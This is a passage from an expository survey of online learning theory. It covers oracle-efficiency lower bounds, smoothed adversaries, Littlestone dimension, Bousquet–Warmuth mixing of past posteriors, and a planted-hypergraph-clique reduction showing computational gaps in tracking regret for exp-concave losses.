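In round t, the adversary plays the number of the good expert in block t. The good experts in blocks t and later lose nothing and all other experts lose 1, so the good expert in the last block never loses. The learner finds out which expert in block t is good only after round t, and that expert loses 1 in every later round. To avoid losses, the learner has to find a good expert in a later block before the adversary reveals it.

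The optimization oracle does not help with this search, because it can always return a number that the learner gave it. If the learner's list contains good numbers, the largest of them is a best expert for the list. If it contains none, every expert loses 1 on the whole list and any answer is correct. The learner therefore has to search a block by looking up losses one at a time, and the good expert could be anywhere in it.

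With 10^12 experts, the construction has a million blocks of a million experts each. A learner must examine at least 250,000 experts on average to get its average regret below 1/2. Hedge examines all 10^12, and its average regret after a million rounds is at most 0.004. The paper's appendix adapts the construction to classifiers with two labels, where the bound is again of order √N.

The bound also applies to continuous decisions. We can place the experts at the corners of a d-dimensional cube, where N = 2^d, and define the loss at any other point as the average loss after rounding each coordinate at random to 0 or 1. After rescaling, these losses change by at most the distance the learner moves, but they are not convex. Reaching low average regret takes time of order 2^(d/2), up to a polynomial factor in d, even with an oracle for the offline problem. For d = 100, this is about 10^15 steps.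 Gradient descent avoids this exponential time when the losses are convex.

### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player picks a row of an N × N table, the other picks a column, and the row player pays the column player the number in that cell. An ε-equilibrium is a pair of random strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching alone. If two online learners play each other, their average strategies form an ε-equilibrium, with ε at most the sum of their average regrets.

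The optimization oracle becomes a best-response oracle, which returns a player's best row or column against a given strategy. Hazan and Koren's learner finds an ε-equilibrium in time of order √N/ε², up to logarithmic factors, compared with N for methods without the oracle.

Their lower bound uses a 1983 theorem of David Aldous, which Scott Aaronson later sharpened. Suppose every corner of a cube with N corners has a height, and every corner except one, the peak, has a higher neighbor. Finding whether the peak's height is even or odd takes √N queries, up to logarithmic factors. In the game, each player picks a corner. If both pick the peak, the payment is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether the peak's height is even or odd. Otherwise, the payment is 1 if the column player's corner is higher and 0 if it is not.

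At equilibrium, both players pick the peak, so a good estimate of the payment reveals the parity. If the opponent never plays the peak, a best response is the highest neighbor of the corners the opponent uses. Each oracle call therefore moves the player only one step uphill, and finding the equilibrium also takes about √N steps.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The number of experts is a poor measure of difficulty for many classes and useless for infinite ones. For classes of functions that label points 0 or 1, theorists use two other measures.

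The VC dimension is the largest number d of points that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. The Littlestone dimension is the largest d for which an adversary can choose d points one at a time, each based on the labels of the earlier ones, so that every one of the 2^d possible label sequences fits some function in the class. It is therefore at least the VC dimension and at most log₂ N.

The VC dimension determines how many random examples a learner needs. The Littlestone dimension is the lowest number of mistakes that a deterministic online learner can guarantee when some function in the class labels every example correctly. With arbitrary labels, the lowest regret a learner without computational limits can guarantee over T rounds is of order √(dT), where d is the Littlestone dimension.

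Threshold functions show how much the VC and Littlestone dimensions can differ. For thresholds on the numbers from 1 to 1,023, the VC dimension is 1 because a threshold cannot label a smaller number 0 and a larger one 1. The Littlestone dimension is 10, the number of steps in a binary search. For thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, the VC dimension is still 1, but the Littlestone dimension is infinite. In each round, the adversary can present the midpoint of the interval that may still contain the cutoff and choose the label that the learner considers less likely. The learner then errs at least half the time on average, even though a single threshold still fits all the labels.

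### Smoothed adversaries

This adversary needs to choose points with unlimited precision. In smoothed online learning, the adversary instead chooses a distribution in each round, and a point is drawn at random from it. The distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution, such as the uniform one. If σ = 1, the points are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0, the adversary can choose almost any point. The labels can be arbitrary. With σ = 0.01 and the uniform distribution on the interval, for example, the adversary cannot confine a point to a region with total length below 0.01, so its midpoint strategy stops working after about seven rounds.

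Nika Haghtalab, Tim Roughgarden and Abhishek Shetty had already shown that regret against such an adversary is of order √(dT log(T/σ)), where d is now the VC dimension. Their algorithm is inefficient because it lists a set of representative functions that is exponentially large in d. In 2022, two groups independently found efficient learners that use an optimization oracle.

Their proofs rely on the fact that a smoothed adversary is partly predictable. We draw K points from the base distribution and keep each one with probability σ times the ratio of the adversary's density to the base density there, a product that is at most 1. A random pick from the remaining points has exactly the adversary's distribution. This fails only if no points remain, which happens with probability (1 − σ)^K, or about three in ten million for σ = 0.01 and K = 1,500. A learner can therefore draw random points itself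 and use them as stand-ins for the adversary's future ones.

*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) gives an improper learner that calls the oracle twice per round. The learner adds randomly labeled stand-in points to the past data, finds the best loss with each possible label for the current point, and bases its prediction on the difference between the two losses. The paper also gives a proper learner that calls the oracle once per round, a version of follow-the-perturbed-leader whose noise comes from random points.

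In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022), Haghtalab, Han and colleagues further reduced the regret of a one-call learner. In each round, their algorithm draws a random number of points with mean T/√σ, labels them by coin flips, adds them to the past data and plays the function the oracle returns. The number of points follows a Poisson distribution, which makes the counts at different places independent. They used this independence to show that one new example barely changes the distribution of the learner's choice.

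The table gives the rates for two labels without constants or logarithms of T. The last column uses a VC dimension of 10, a million rounds and σ = 0.0001.

| Learner | Oracle calls per round | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient algorithm | none | √(dT log(1/σ)) | 9,600 |
| Block and colleagues, improper | 2 | √(dT/σ) | 316,000 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | 1 | √(dT/√σ) | 31,600 |

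The learner must be able to sample from the base distribution. If it doesn't know this distribution, an adversary can choose one to fit the sequence the adversary plays. Block and colleagues show that any learner of thresholds then has regret of at least T/2 in games of up to 1/σ rounds.

### Why the remaining gap is hard to close

The efficient learners' regret grows with a power of 1/σ rather than with log(1/σ). On a domain with 1/σ points, every adversary is σ-smooth, because even a distribution concentrated on a single point has density 1/σ relative to the uniform one, so constructions like Hazan and Koren's apply. Block and colleagues showed that a proper learner with an optimization oracle needs at least about 1/√σ steps to guarantee regret below T/200 for all classes of at most 1/σ functions.

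For example, if the points are 128-bit strings and the adversary can choose any of them, 1/√σ is 2^64. The inefficient algorithm's regret depends on σ only through log(1/σ), so it is still low in a game of moderate length.

Haghtalab and colleagues proved a bound with a sharper rate. If d is at most 1/σ, a proper learner with regret well below √(T√(d/σ)) needs more than about √(d/σ) steps in total. This regret rate grows with 1/σ in the same way as their own algorithm's regret, and they conjecture that no efficient learner can improve on it. The theorem is far from proving this conjecture, because in the table's example √(d/σ) is only about 316 steps, while the game has a million rounds.

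### Infinite classes with an oracle

Even if an adversary can choose the points freely, a learner can do well on infinite classes with finite Littlestone dimension. When some function in the class is always right, the standard optimal algorithm, also from Littlestone's 1988 paper, makes the fewest possible mistakes. It predicts the label for which the functions that remain consistent have the larger Littlestone dimension. But under standard complexity assumptions, even approximating this dimension takes more than polynomial time in the size of a table that lists every function's label for every point.

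Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, replaced this computation with calls to an oracle that returns some function consistent with given examples. ERM stands for empirical risk minimization, the usual name for finding the best function for past data. Their learner works as follows:

1. It keeps a pool of functions, starting with one, and predicts by a weighted majority vote.
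2. After each mistake, it lowers the weights of the functions that were wrong.
3. After a number of mistakes proportional to the logarithm of the pool's size, it asks the oracle for a function that fits all past examples and adds it to the pool.

Multiplicative weights has low regret against the functions in the pool. The vote was wrong in every round the algorithm counted, so every function in the pool must have erred in a constant fraction of those rounds. But each new function is right on all the earlier examples. The functions and the groups of mistakes therefore form a staircase pattern like that of threshold functions. A class with finite Littlestone dimension contains only staircases of limited length, so the learner eventually stops making mistakes.

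The number of mistakes can be exponential in the Littlestone dimension. Later work showed that this is unavoidable for a learner that has only oracle access. For a class of Littlestone dimension 20, a learner that knows the class can guarantee at most 20 mistakes, while an oracle learner may have to make on the order of a million.

The 2023 paper also uses best-response oracles to solve games with infinitely many actions. Each player starts with one action and repeatedly adds actions that improve its result against the other player's current set, until neither can gain much by adding another. Similar "double oracle" methods were already common in practice for large games. The paper gives conditions under which its version reaches an approximate equilibrium.

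### Regret against the number of oracle calls

With arbitrary labels, the usual approach considers how a learner for the error-free case would behave on the labels of the best function instead of the true ones. This learner makes at most M mistakes, but we don't know in which rounds, so we create one expert for every set of at most M rounds and run Hedge over these roughly T^M experts. For the oracle learner, M is exponential in the Littlestone dimension, so the number of oracle calls is doubly exponential in that dimension.

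Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) noticed in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* that most of these experts produce label sequences that fit no function in the class. Their algorithm keeps a list of possible label sequences. In every round it extends each one by both labels and uses an oracle to drop any extension that no function fits. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension v can label t points in at most about t^v ways, so the algorithm needs on the order of T^(v+1) oracle calls in total. Dropping sequences does not increase the regret bound, because the best function's sequence always stays on the list.

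For thresholds on the numbers from 1 to 1,023, binary search makes at most 10 mistakes when some threshold fits every label. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the usual approach would need about 2.7 × 10^23 experts. The new algorithm makes only about a million oracle calls, because thresholds can label 1,000 points in at most 1,001 ways.

A learner can also make fewer calls but incur more regret by working with a random subset of the rounds. For any c between 0 and 1, Attias and colleagues achieve regret of order T^(1−c/2), up to logarithms and factors that depend on the class, using on the order of T^(1+cv) calls.

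They also prove a lower bound for learners that make at most Q calls. In the hard class, an unknown partition divides the points into blocks, and each function labels one block 1 and everything else 0. The game against the learner goes like this:

1. The adversary takes two new blocks and presents points from both in an order that reveals nothing about which block they belong to. It labels the points in one block 1 and those in the other 0.
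2. Until the learner calls the oracle, each label is a fair coin flip from its point of view.
3. After a round with a call, the adversary switches to two new blocks.

There are at most Q + 1 phases, and about half of all T labels are 1. The best function in hindsight is right about every point in the phase with the most 1s, so it avoids at least a 1/(Q + 1) fraction of the roughly T/2 mistakes. The learner errs in about half of all rounds, so its regret is at least T/(2(Q + 1)) − Q/2. With 100 calls in a million rounds, this is about 4,900. The class has Littlestone dimension 1, so a learner that knew the blocks could have regret of order √T, or about 1,000 here.

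Hazan and Koren's bound counts total time, while this bound counts only oracle calls and allows unlimited computation between them. It is useful only if Q is well below √T. The best possible tradeoff is unknown between √T calls and the T^(v+1) calls that the algorithm makes.

### Linear optimization over convex sets

For convex losses, the tradeoff between oracle calls and regret is known up to constants. The projection step in online gradient descent can be slow. A learner can instead use an oracle that minimizes a linear function over the set of allowed decisions. If the decisions are routes, for example, the oracle computes a shortest path. In 2012, Hazan and Satyen Kale gave a method that makes one oracle call per round and has regret of order T^(3/4) over T rounds.

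*Lower Bounds for Linear-Oracle Online Learning* (2026) proves that no deterministic learner can do better with a constant number of calls per round if its bound must hold in every dimension. The adversary keeps changing the losses so that one comparator stays ahead of the points that the oracle has returned so far. Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Oracle–Regret Tradeoffs for Projection-Free Online Convex Optimization*, extends this to randomized learners and any number of calls. If Q is the total number of calls, the best possible regret is of order

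GD · max(√T, T/(1 + Q)^(1/4)),

where G bounds the slope of the losses and D is the diameter of the set. The learner starts with only a small ball that it knows to be inside the set. To be sure of staying in the set, it has to play averages of points from the ball and points that the oracle has returned.

Regret of order √T therefore takes about T² calls. Over a million rounds with G = D = 1, one call per round gives regret of about 31,600, up to constants, and regret of 1,000 would take about 10^12 calls. Follow-the-perturbed-leader has regret of order √T for linear losses with one call per round, but this does not contradict the theorem because its regret bound also grows with the dimension.

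### When the learner can see inside the class

All of these lower bounds assume that the learner has no information about the class except the oracle's answers. In Hazan and Koren's construction with 10^12 experts, writing down the positions of the million good ones takes about 20 million bits. A learner given this list could play the last good expert in every round and lose nothing. The classes in most applications have short descriptions, and the bounds do not apply to algorithms that use those descriptions.

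On the street grid, for instance, √N is about 370,000, but a driver who knows that travel times add up over blocks needs only one shortest-path computation per trip.

Miroslav Dudík and colleagues found a more general condition in 2017. Their version of follow-the-perturbed-leader draws a few random numbers and converts them into noise for each expert, using a matrix with one row per expert. As *Adaptive Oracle-Efficient Online Learning* (2022) explains, the learner can reach the optimal regret if every two rows are sufficiently different and the oracle can handle the noise as extra data.

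No known polynomial-time algorithm achieves the optimal number of mistakes on every class, even when given the class as a complete table. Halving is efficient in this setting, but its mistake bound grows with the number of functions. The 2023 algorithm of Assos and colleagues runs in time linear in the size of the table. The number of mistakes it makes depends only on the Littlestone dimension, but the dependence is exponential.

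A learner may also do well without solving the offline problem at all, as the matrix learner does in online max-cut.

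## 2002 to 2026: competing with a comparator that returns to a few decisions

In most of the games so far, the comparator is a single expert or decision for the whole game, which is a weak benchmark when conditions change. An electricity company that forecasts demand, for example, may need one rule for ordinary weeks and another for heat waves. A stronger comparator can switch k times but uses only m different decisions, so it keeps returning to earlier ones. The learner's tracking regret is its total loss minus that of the best such comparator.

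If the decisions come from a list of experts, an efficient learner can get close to the lowest possible tracking regret. If they are points in a d-dimensional space, Assos and colleagues showed in October 2026 that efficient learners must do much worse than slow ones, assuming that planted cliques in hypergraphs are hard to detect.

### Freund's question

In 2000, Yoav Freund asked whether a learner can compete with a comparator that switches k times among m experts from a much longer list of N. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) gave an efficient algorithm that does this.

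Their bounds are easiest to see with logarithmic loss. Each expert gives a probability for every possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The learner predicts the average of the experts' probabilities, weighted as in Hedge with η = 1. Its loss in round t is ln(W_{t−1}/W_t), where W_t is the sum of the weights after round t. These losses add up to ln N − ln W_T over the whole game. Since W_T is at least exp(−L_best), the regret is at most ln N. For a million experts this is 13.8, however long the game lasts.

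The same bound applies to switching comparators if we treat each of them as an expert. To describe a comparator, we name its m experts, the k places where it switches and the expert for each segment between switches. There are m choices for the first segment and m − 1 for each later one. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the number of comparators is

C(N, m) · C(T − 1, k) · m(m − 1)^k,

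and its logarithm is roughly

m ln(N/m) + k ln(T/k) + k ln m.

The first term accounts for finding the m experts, the second for finding the switches, and the third for choosing an expert after each switch. For logarithmic loss, no learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor when m is much smaller than N and k, and k is much smaller than T.

If the comparator switches 100 times among 3 of a million experts in a game of 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 667, and only 40 of that comes from finding the three experts. If the comparator could use a new expert in every segment, the bound would be about 1,950.

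### Mixing past posteriors

A learner that listed every comparator in this example would need about 10^290 weights. Freund suggested a faster method that runs a separate learner on every possible group of m experts, but this still takes 5 × 10^17 weights.

Those separate learners use Fixed-Share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998. Fixed-Share runs exponential weights, but after each round it also takes a small fraction α of every expert's weight and spreads it evenly over all the experts. This keeps every weight large enough for the learner to respond quickly when an expert improves. Fixed-Share is efficient when run on the full list, but every switch adds about ln N to its regret, even if the comparator returns to an expert it has used before.

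Bousquet and Warmuth changed where the algorithm puts the fraction α. They call the weights after a round's update a posterior, and their algorithm does the following in each round:

1. It predicts with the current weights.
2. It multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−loss) and rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the new posterior.
3. For the next round, it uses 1 − α times the new posterior plus α times an average of all earlier posteriors, including the uniform starting weights.

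An expert that did well long ago had a large weight in some old posteriors, so the average preserves part of that weight. To see how this affects regret, let v be an expert's weight before a round and v′ its weight after step 2. Under logarithmic loss, the learner's loss exceeds the expert's by exactly ln(v′/v). Within a segment, these terms nearly cancel from one round to the next, and what remains is the growth of ln v over the segment. When the comparator returns to the expert in round t, the expert's weight is at least about α/t times its weight at the end of its last segment. The learner therefore pays ln(t/α) for the return and doesn't have to start again from 1/N. Adding everything up gives regret of at most

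m ln N + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α)) + k ln(T − 1),

where ln N now appears m times instead of k + 1 times.

The last term becomes smaller if the average favors recent posteriors, weighting the posterior of round s in proportion to 1/(t − s). Storing every posterior would take too much memory, but the algorithm can group old rounds into blocks whose lengths are powers of 2 and keep one average per block. This grouping adds at most ln 2 to the regret for each switch. The table gives the bounds for the example, with α = k/(T − 1).

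| Learner | Regret bound | Weights stored |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-Share on every group of three experts | about 670 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Fixed-Share on the full list | 1,955 | 1 million |
| Mixing past posteriors, plain average | 1,522 | 2 million |
| Mixing past posteriors, recent rounds weighted more | 1,433 | at most 27 million |

The best bound for an efficient algorithm here is about twice the bound for the slow algorithm, because it counts the timing of the switches twice. In experiments with 20,000 simulated experts, the weights of experts that had been good before stayed well above the rest, and the learner recovered faster when one of them became the best again.

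Finding the best comparator in hindsight is NP-complete, and so is just deciding whether some comparator makes no mistakes. Bousquet and Warmuth prove this by a reduction from three-dimensional matching. The input to that problem is three groups of q elements and a list of triples with one element from each group, and the task is to decide whether q of the triples cover every element exactly once. The reduction creates one round per element and one expert per triple, and each expert is right only in the rounds for the three elements in its triple. A comparator that uses q experts and makes no mistakes therefore exists exactly when a matching does.

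They did not know how to turn this into a lower bound for online learners. The instances have only 3q rounds and the regret bound is larger than 3q, so a learner can satisfy the bound without finding the matching. As in online max-cut, an efficient learner has low regret even though the best comparator is hard to find.

Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Freezing and Sleeping*, extended the method to experts that themselves learn from the data. Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen (2012), in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, explained the mixing step as Bayesian inference, using experts that sit out some rounds.

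### Exp-concave losses

In the rest of this section, the learner plays a point x in a bounded convex set in d dimensions, and the losses are convex functions. In the electricity example, x could contain the weights of d measurements, such as temperature and time of day, and the loss could be the squared error of the forecast. The comparator might use one set of weights in ordinary weeks and another in heat waves.

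A function f is α-exp-concave if exp(−αf) is concave. (This α is unrelated to the fraction in Fixed-Share.) For a function of one variable, the second derivative of exp(−αf) is α exp(−αf)(αf′² − f″), so the condition is f″ ≥ αf′². The function must therefore curve wherever it is steep. In several dimensions, it must curve along its gradient but can be flat in directions perpendicular to it.

Squared error is exp-concave as long as the predictions and outcomes are bounded. One day's loss depends on x only through a weighted sum of its d numbers, so the loss does not change when x moves in a direction that keeps this sum the same. By contrast, a strongly convex function curves by at least some fixed amount in every direction. If its gradients are bounded, it is also exp-concave. A linear function does not curve at all, so it is convex but not strongly convex, and it is exp-concave only if it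 is constant.

Exp-concavity lets the learner use the argument for logarithmic loss. If it assigns probabilities p_i to points x_i and plays their average, concavity gives

f(Σ p_i x_i) ≤ −(1/α) ln Σ p_i exp(−αf(x_i)).

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the change in the sum of the weights, divided by −α. The learner's regret against N points is therefore at most (ln N)/α.

### A slow algorithm and a fast one

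The slow algorithm covers the set, which has diameter D, with a fine grid and treats each grid point as an expert. If the losses change by at most G per unit of distance, it is enough for every point in the set to have a grid point within 1/(GT). Moving each of the comparator's m points to its nearest grid point then adds at most 1 to the comparator's total loss and creates no new points or switches.

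Such a grid needs at most (1 + 2DGT)^d points, which is about 10^63 when D = 2, G = 1/2, d = 10 and T is a million rounds. The regret depends on the grid size only through its logarithm, which is of order d log T. Mixing past posteriors on the grid therefore has regret Õ(md + k), where Õ hides logarithmic factors, but its running time is exponential in d.

The learner could try to store the weights as a formula instead of a list. Without mixing, this works well, because the weight of x is proportional to exp(−α · total loss of x). But each mixing step combines the latest posterior with all the older ones, so after t rounds the formula has 2^t terms, one for every subset of the rounds. If the learner keeps a list of weights instead, these terms add up to one number per expert, so it never has to store them separately.

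The fast algorithm builds on Online Newton Step, which Hazan, Agarwal and Kale published in 2007. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization*, describe it as the standard method for a comparator that never switches. It resembles gradient descent but keeps a d × d matrix A, which starts as a multiple εI of the identity matrix. After each round, with g the gradient of the loss at the learner's point:

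1. The algorithm adds the matrix ggᵀ to A.
2. It moves the point by −A⁻¹g/γ, where γ is half the smaller of α and 1/(DG).
3. If the new point lies outside the set, it returns to the nearest point of the set, where the matrix A defines the distance.

The matrix A is large in directions with many past gradients, so the learner takes short steps in them.

The analysis is similar to the one for gradient descent. Exp-concavity improves the basic inequality for a comparator u to

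f(x) − f(u) ≤ g · (x − u) − (γ/2)(g · (x − u))².

The additional term exactly offsets the cost of changing the distance in every round. What remains is the sum of gᵀA⁻¹g/(2γ) over all rounds, which grows only with the logarithm of the determinant of A. The regret is at most

(d/(2γ)) ln(1 + G²T/(dε)) + γεD²/8.

For d = 10, D = G = α = ε = 1 and a million rounds, this is about 115, compared with 1,000 for gradient descent. In general, no learner can achieve regret of lower order than d log T.

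The third step is the slowest, taking about d³ operations in practice. Wang and colleagues let the point move within a larger ball and bring it back only when it leaves that ball. This reduces the number of slow steps from as many as T to order √(T log T), or about 3,700 in a million rounds, without changing the order of the regret.

To compete with a comparator that switches, the learner has to restart, but it doesn't know when the switches happen. In *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, Hazan and Seshadhri (2009) therefore start a new copy of the algorithm in every round and combine the copies by exponential weights. To save time, they delete a copy that starts in round i = 2^a · b, with b odd, after 2^(a+2) + 1 rounds. For example, the copy from round 97 runs for 5 rounds and the copy from round 96 for 129. Only about log T copies are active at any time, but in any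 stretch of rounds, some copy that started in the first half is still running at the end. The combined learner has regret of order d log² T on every interval, so its regret over k + 1 segments is Õ(dk).

*Logarithmic Switching Regret for Online Convex Optimization* (Yang et al., 2026) reduced the logarithmic factors. But its method also learns each segment separately, so it must relearn d numbers after every switch, even if the comparator returns to a point it has used many times. With two points and 10,000 switches, the slow algorithm in effect learns 2d numbers in total, while the fast one learns 10,000 · d.

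### Planted cliques in hypergraphs

The lower bound of Assos and colleagues for this problem relies on planted cliques in hypergraphs. In an r-uniform hypergraph, each edge joins r vertices instead of two. The hypergraphic planted clique problem is to distinguish two distributions over such hypergraphs on n vertices. In the first, each set of r vertices is an edge with probability 1/2. The second is the same, except that every missing edge among q random vertices is added. With r = 2, this is the ordinary planted clique problem. Luo and Zhang (2020), in *Open Problem: Average-Case Hardness of Hypergraphic Planted Clique Detection*, conjectured that for every fixed r, no efficient test can tell the two distributions apart if q is at most n^β for some constant β below 1/2. This assumption is at least as strong as the ordinary one, because the hypergraph problem is no harder than the graph problem.

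An algorithm with unlimited computing time can detect much smaller cliques. The largest clique in a purely random hypergraph with r = 4 has about (24 log₂ n)^(1/3) vertices, or about nine when n is 10 billion. The efficient method that Luo and Zhang cite needs a clique with on the order of √n vertices, or 100,000 for the same n.

### From a hypergraph to a sequence of losses

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, proposed the central idea of reducing this problem to online learning, and Assos and colleagues refined the argument and strengthened the bound. The simplest version uses r = 4 and clique size q = n^β with β between 1/3 and 1/2. It turns a hypergraph into a game in the unit ball with d = q² dimensions:

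1. We split the vertices into four parts. The third part has d vertices, one for each coordinate of x, and the other three share the remaining vertices equally.
2. We create a block of rounds for every pair of vertices i and j from the first and second parts.
3. Within a block, there is one round for each vertex ℓ in the third part and each vertex v in the fourth. The label Y is 1 if i, j, ℓ and v form an edge and −1 if they don't. The loss is (x_ℓ − Y)²/8.

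In each round, the learner predicts one label using one coordinate of its point. Each label comes from a different set of four vertices, so no two labels depend on the same possible edge. The losses are 1-exp-concave because their second derivative is 1/4 and their squared first derivative, (x_ℓ − Y)²/16, is at most 1/4.

When there is a planted clique, a comparator with only two points does well. One point is the origin, which predicts 0 for every label. The other is q/(2n) on the clique's coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The comparator plays this second point in the active blocks, those in which i and j both belong to the clique, and the origin in all other blocks. It switches at most twice per active block, so the number of switches k is of order q² = d.

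In an active block, if ℓ also belongs to the clique, about a q/n fraction of the vertices v do too. For these, the label is certainly 1. All other labels are fair coin flips, so the average label is about q/n instead of 0, and predicting a small positive number beats predicting 0. A prediction of b gains

bY/4 − b²/8

over the origin in a single round. For b = q/(2n), the gain is of order q²/n² per round on average. Multiplying the number of active blocks, the number of clique coordinates and the gain for each coordinate in a block gives the comparator's advantage over the origin:

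q² · (q³/n) · (q²/n) = q⁷/n².

Suppose, as in the earlier example for ordinary graphs, that n is 10 billion and q is 10,000. Then d is 100 million, about 100 coordinates belong to the clique, and about 11 million blocks are active. For one clique coordinate in one active block, there are 3.3 billion labels, and the clique fixes about 3,300 of them. The sum of the other labels typically fluctuates by about 57,000, which hides the pattern. A learner could detect the pattern by summing labels over many active blocks, but it would need a list of those blocks. The comparator is chosen using that list, and its total advantage is about 340,000.

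### Why a lucky learner cannot pass the test

Like the payoff test of Awasthi and colleagues, the reduction detects the clique from the learner's total score. The score here is the learner's gain G, which is the total loss of the origin minus the learner's total loss. The comparator's advantage Δ is the total loss of the origin minus the comparator's total loss. Subtracting one from the other gives

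G = Δ − Regret.

If the regret is at most a quarter of Δ, the learner gains at least three quarters of Δ on average when there is a clique.

It remains to show that the learner gains almost nothing under the null distribution. Every new label is then a fair coin flip, whatever the learner has seen. If the learner's prediction is b, the gain in that round is b/4 − b²/8 or −b/4 − b²/8 with equal probability. The expected value of its exponential is therefore

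exp(−b²/8) · cosh(b/4), where cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2.

Since cosh(z) is at most exp(z²/2), this is at most exp(−b²/8 + b²/32) = exp(−3b²/32), which is at most 1. Multiplying over all rounds shows that the expected value of exp(G) is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that G reaches z is at most e^(−z).

This bound does not depend on the number of rounds. The game in the example has about 4 × 10^36 rounds, but on a random hypergraph the chance of gaining 30 or more is below one in ten trillion. With linear losses, a learner could gain an amount of order √T by luck, which is about 10^18 here. The curvature prevents this because a learner that makes large predictions incurs the penalty b²/8 every time.

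As in the test for ordinary graphs, the reduction averages the gains of many runs on the same losses. It outputs "planted" if the average is at least half the smallest advantage the proof guarantees. On a random hypergraph, the average reaches this threshold with only exponentially small probability. The number of runs is polynomial, so an efficient learner with low enough regret gives an efficient test for planted cliques.

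### The bound

The argument rules out efficient learners with regret much lower than q⁷/n², which equals d^(7/2 − 1/β) when q = n^β and d = q². The slow algorithm has regret of order d on these instances, so the argument shows a computational gap only if the exponent is above 1.

| Clique size that is hard to detect | Excluded regret when k and d are of the same order |
|---|---|
| n^0.40 | below d^1.00 |
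| n^0.42 | below d^1.12 |
| n^0.45 | below d^1.28 |
| n^0.48 | below d^1.42 |
| n^0.49 | below d^1.46 |

In the example with 10 billion vertices, q is exactly n^0.4, so the advantage grows no faster than the slow algorithm's regret. The construction shows a gap only for larger cliques, so it needs a stronger assumption than Awasthi and colleagues did. Their gap followed from the hardness of cliques of size m^0.1 in a graph with m vertices. As β approaches 1/2, n approaches q², and the advantage approaches q³ = d^1.5.

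To vary k and d separately, Assos and colleagues use edges with more vertices. In each edge, p vertices determine the block, s vertices together determine the coordinate, and h vertices provide repeated labels. The comparator then makes order q^p switches in d = q^(2s) dimensions, and its advantage is of order

q^(p + 3s + 2h) / n^(s + h).

As n approaches q², this approaches q^(p + s), which is k√d. If the conjecture holds for every r of at least 4, efficient learners therefore have regret of at least (k√d)^(1−o(1)), where o(1) goes to 0 as d grows. Since k = d^(p/(2s)), we can choose p and s to make k any positive rational power of d.

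The table compares the three rates for d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Switches k | Slow algorithm, d + k | Lower bound for efficient learners, k√d | Efficient algorithm, dk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^5 |
| 100 | 10^4 | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| 10^4 | 2 × 10^4 | 10^6 | 10^8 |
| 10^8 | 10^8 | 10^10 | 10^12 |

With 10,000 switches, efficient learners have at least about 50 times the slow algorithm's regret, and the known efficient learner has 5,000 times the slow algorithm's regret. In the first two rows, k is at most √d, so the lower bound gives no evidence of a gap.

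The theorem also does not cover cases where the number of switches, k, is constant or grows more slowly than every power of d. If k is constant, there is no gap, because dk and d + k are of the same order. For k between a constant and √d, the best regret an efficient algorithm can achieve could be anywhere from about d to dk.

The hard instances need only two points, but the lower bound also applies to every larger m, because a comparator allowed more points can still use two.

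### Convex and strongly convex losses

For general convex losses, the lowest possible tracking regret is of order √(kT), and efficient algorithms reach it. The lower bound shows why it does not help that the comparator returns to old points. It uses a game of k + 1 equal blocks in which the learner plays a number x between −1 and 1, and the loss in each round is x or −x, chosen by a coin flip. The learner's expected loss is 0. In hindsight, one of the points −1 and 1 has a loss of about −√(T/k) in each block, so the regret is of order k · √(T/k) = √(kT). The learner knows the comparator's two points but not which of them is better in the current block, and finding out adds as much regret as learning a new point.

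Learning a new point adds little regret when the losses are strongly convex. For example, if each loss is the squared distance between x and some target point, the learner sees all d coordinates of the target after a single round. If it plays the average of the targets so far, its regret grows only like log T, whatever the dimension, so restarting after every switch gives Õ(k) regret in total. No learner can do better than order k, because an adversary can place the target at −1 or 1 at random at the start of every segment, and the learner's first prediction then has a constant expected loss.

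Exp-concave losses fall between these two cases. They curve enough for a learner to find a good point with logarithmic regret, but each loss may curve in only one direction, so the regret also grows with the dimension d. Remembering an old point can reduce the regret by a factor of up to d, but recognizing when to use it may require finding a hidden pattern such as a clique.

Dimension does not always cause a computational gap for exp-concave losses. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning*, measure how much a comparator changes by its path length P, the total distance it moves. Their learner has regret

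Õ(d + d^(1/3) T^(1/3) P^(2/3))

when P is not too large, and it is efficient if it can quickly find the nearest point of the set under a changing distance. It keeps only about log² T Gaussian distributions, which started at different times and have different widths. When T is at least of order d², no learner can have lower regret in this range, up to logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing time.

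For d = 1,000, a billion rounds and P = 100, the formula gives about 216,000. The comparator's path length is the same whether it jumps to a new point or returns to an old one, so a bound in terms of P does not improve when the comparator returns. A slow learner that remembers old points therefore has no advantage by this measure.

### Between k√d and dk

The hard instances cannot give a lower bound above order k√d with the comparator that Assos and colleagues use. A learner that plays the origin in every round gains 0, so its regret against this comparator equals the advantage, which is at most of order k√d. This learner is nearly optimal unless an efficient learner can find the clique.

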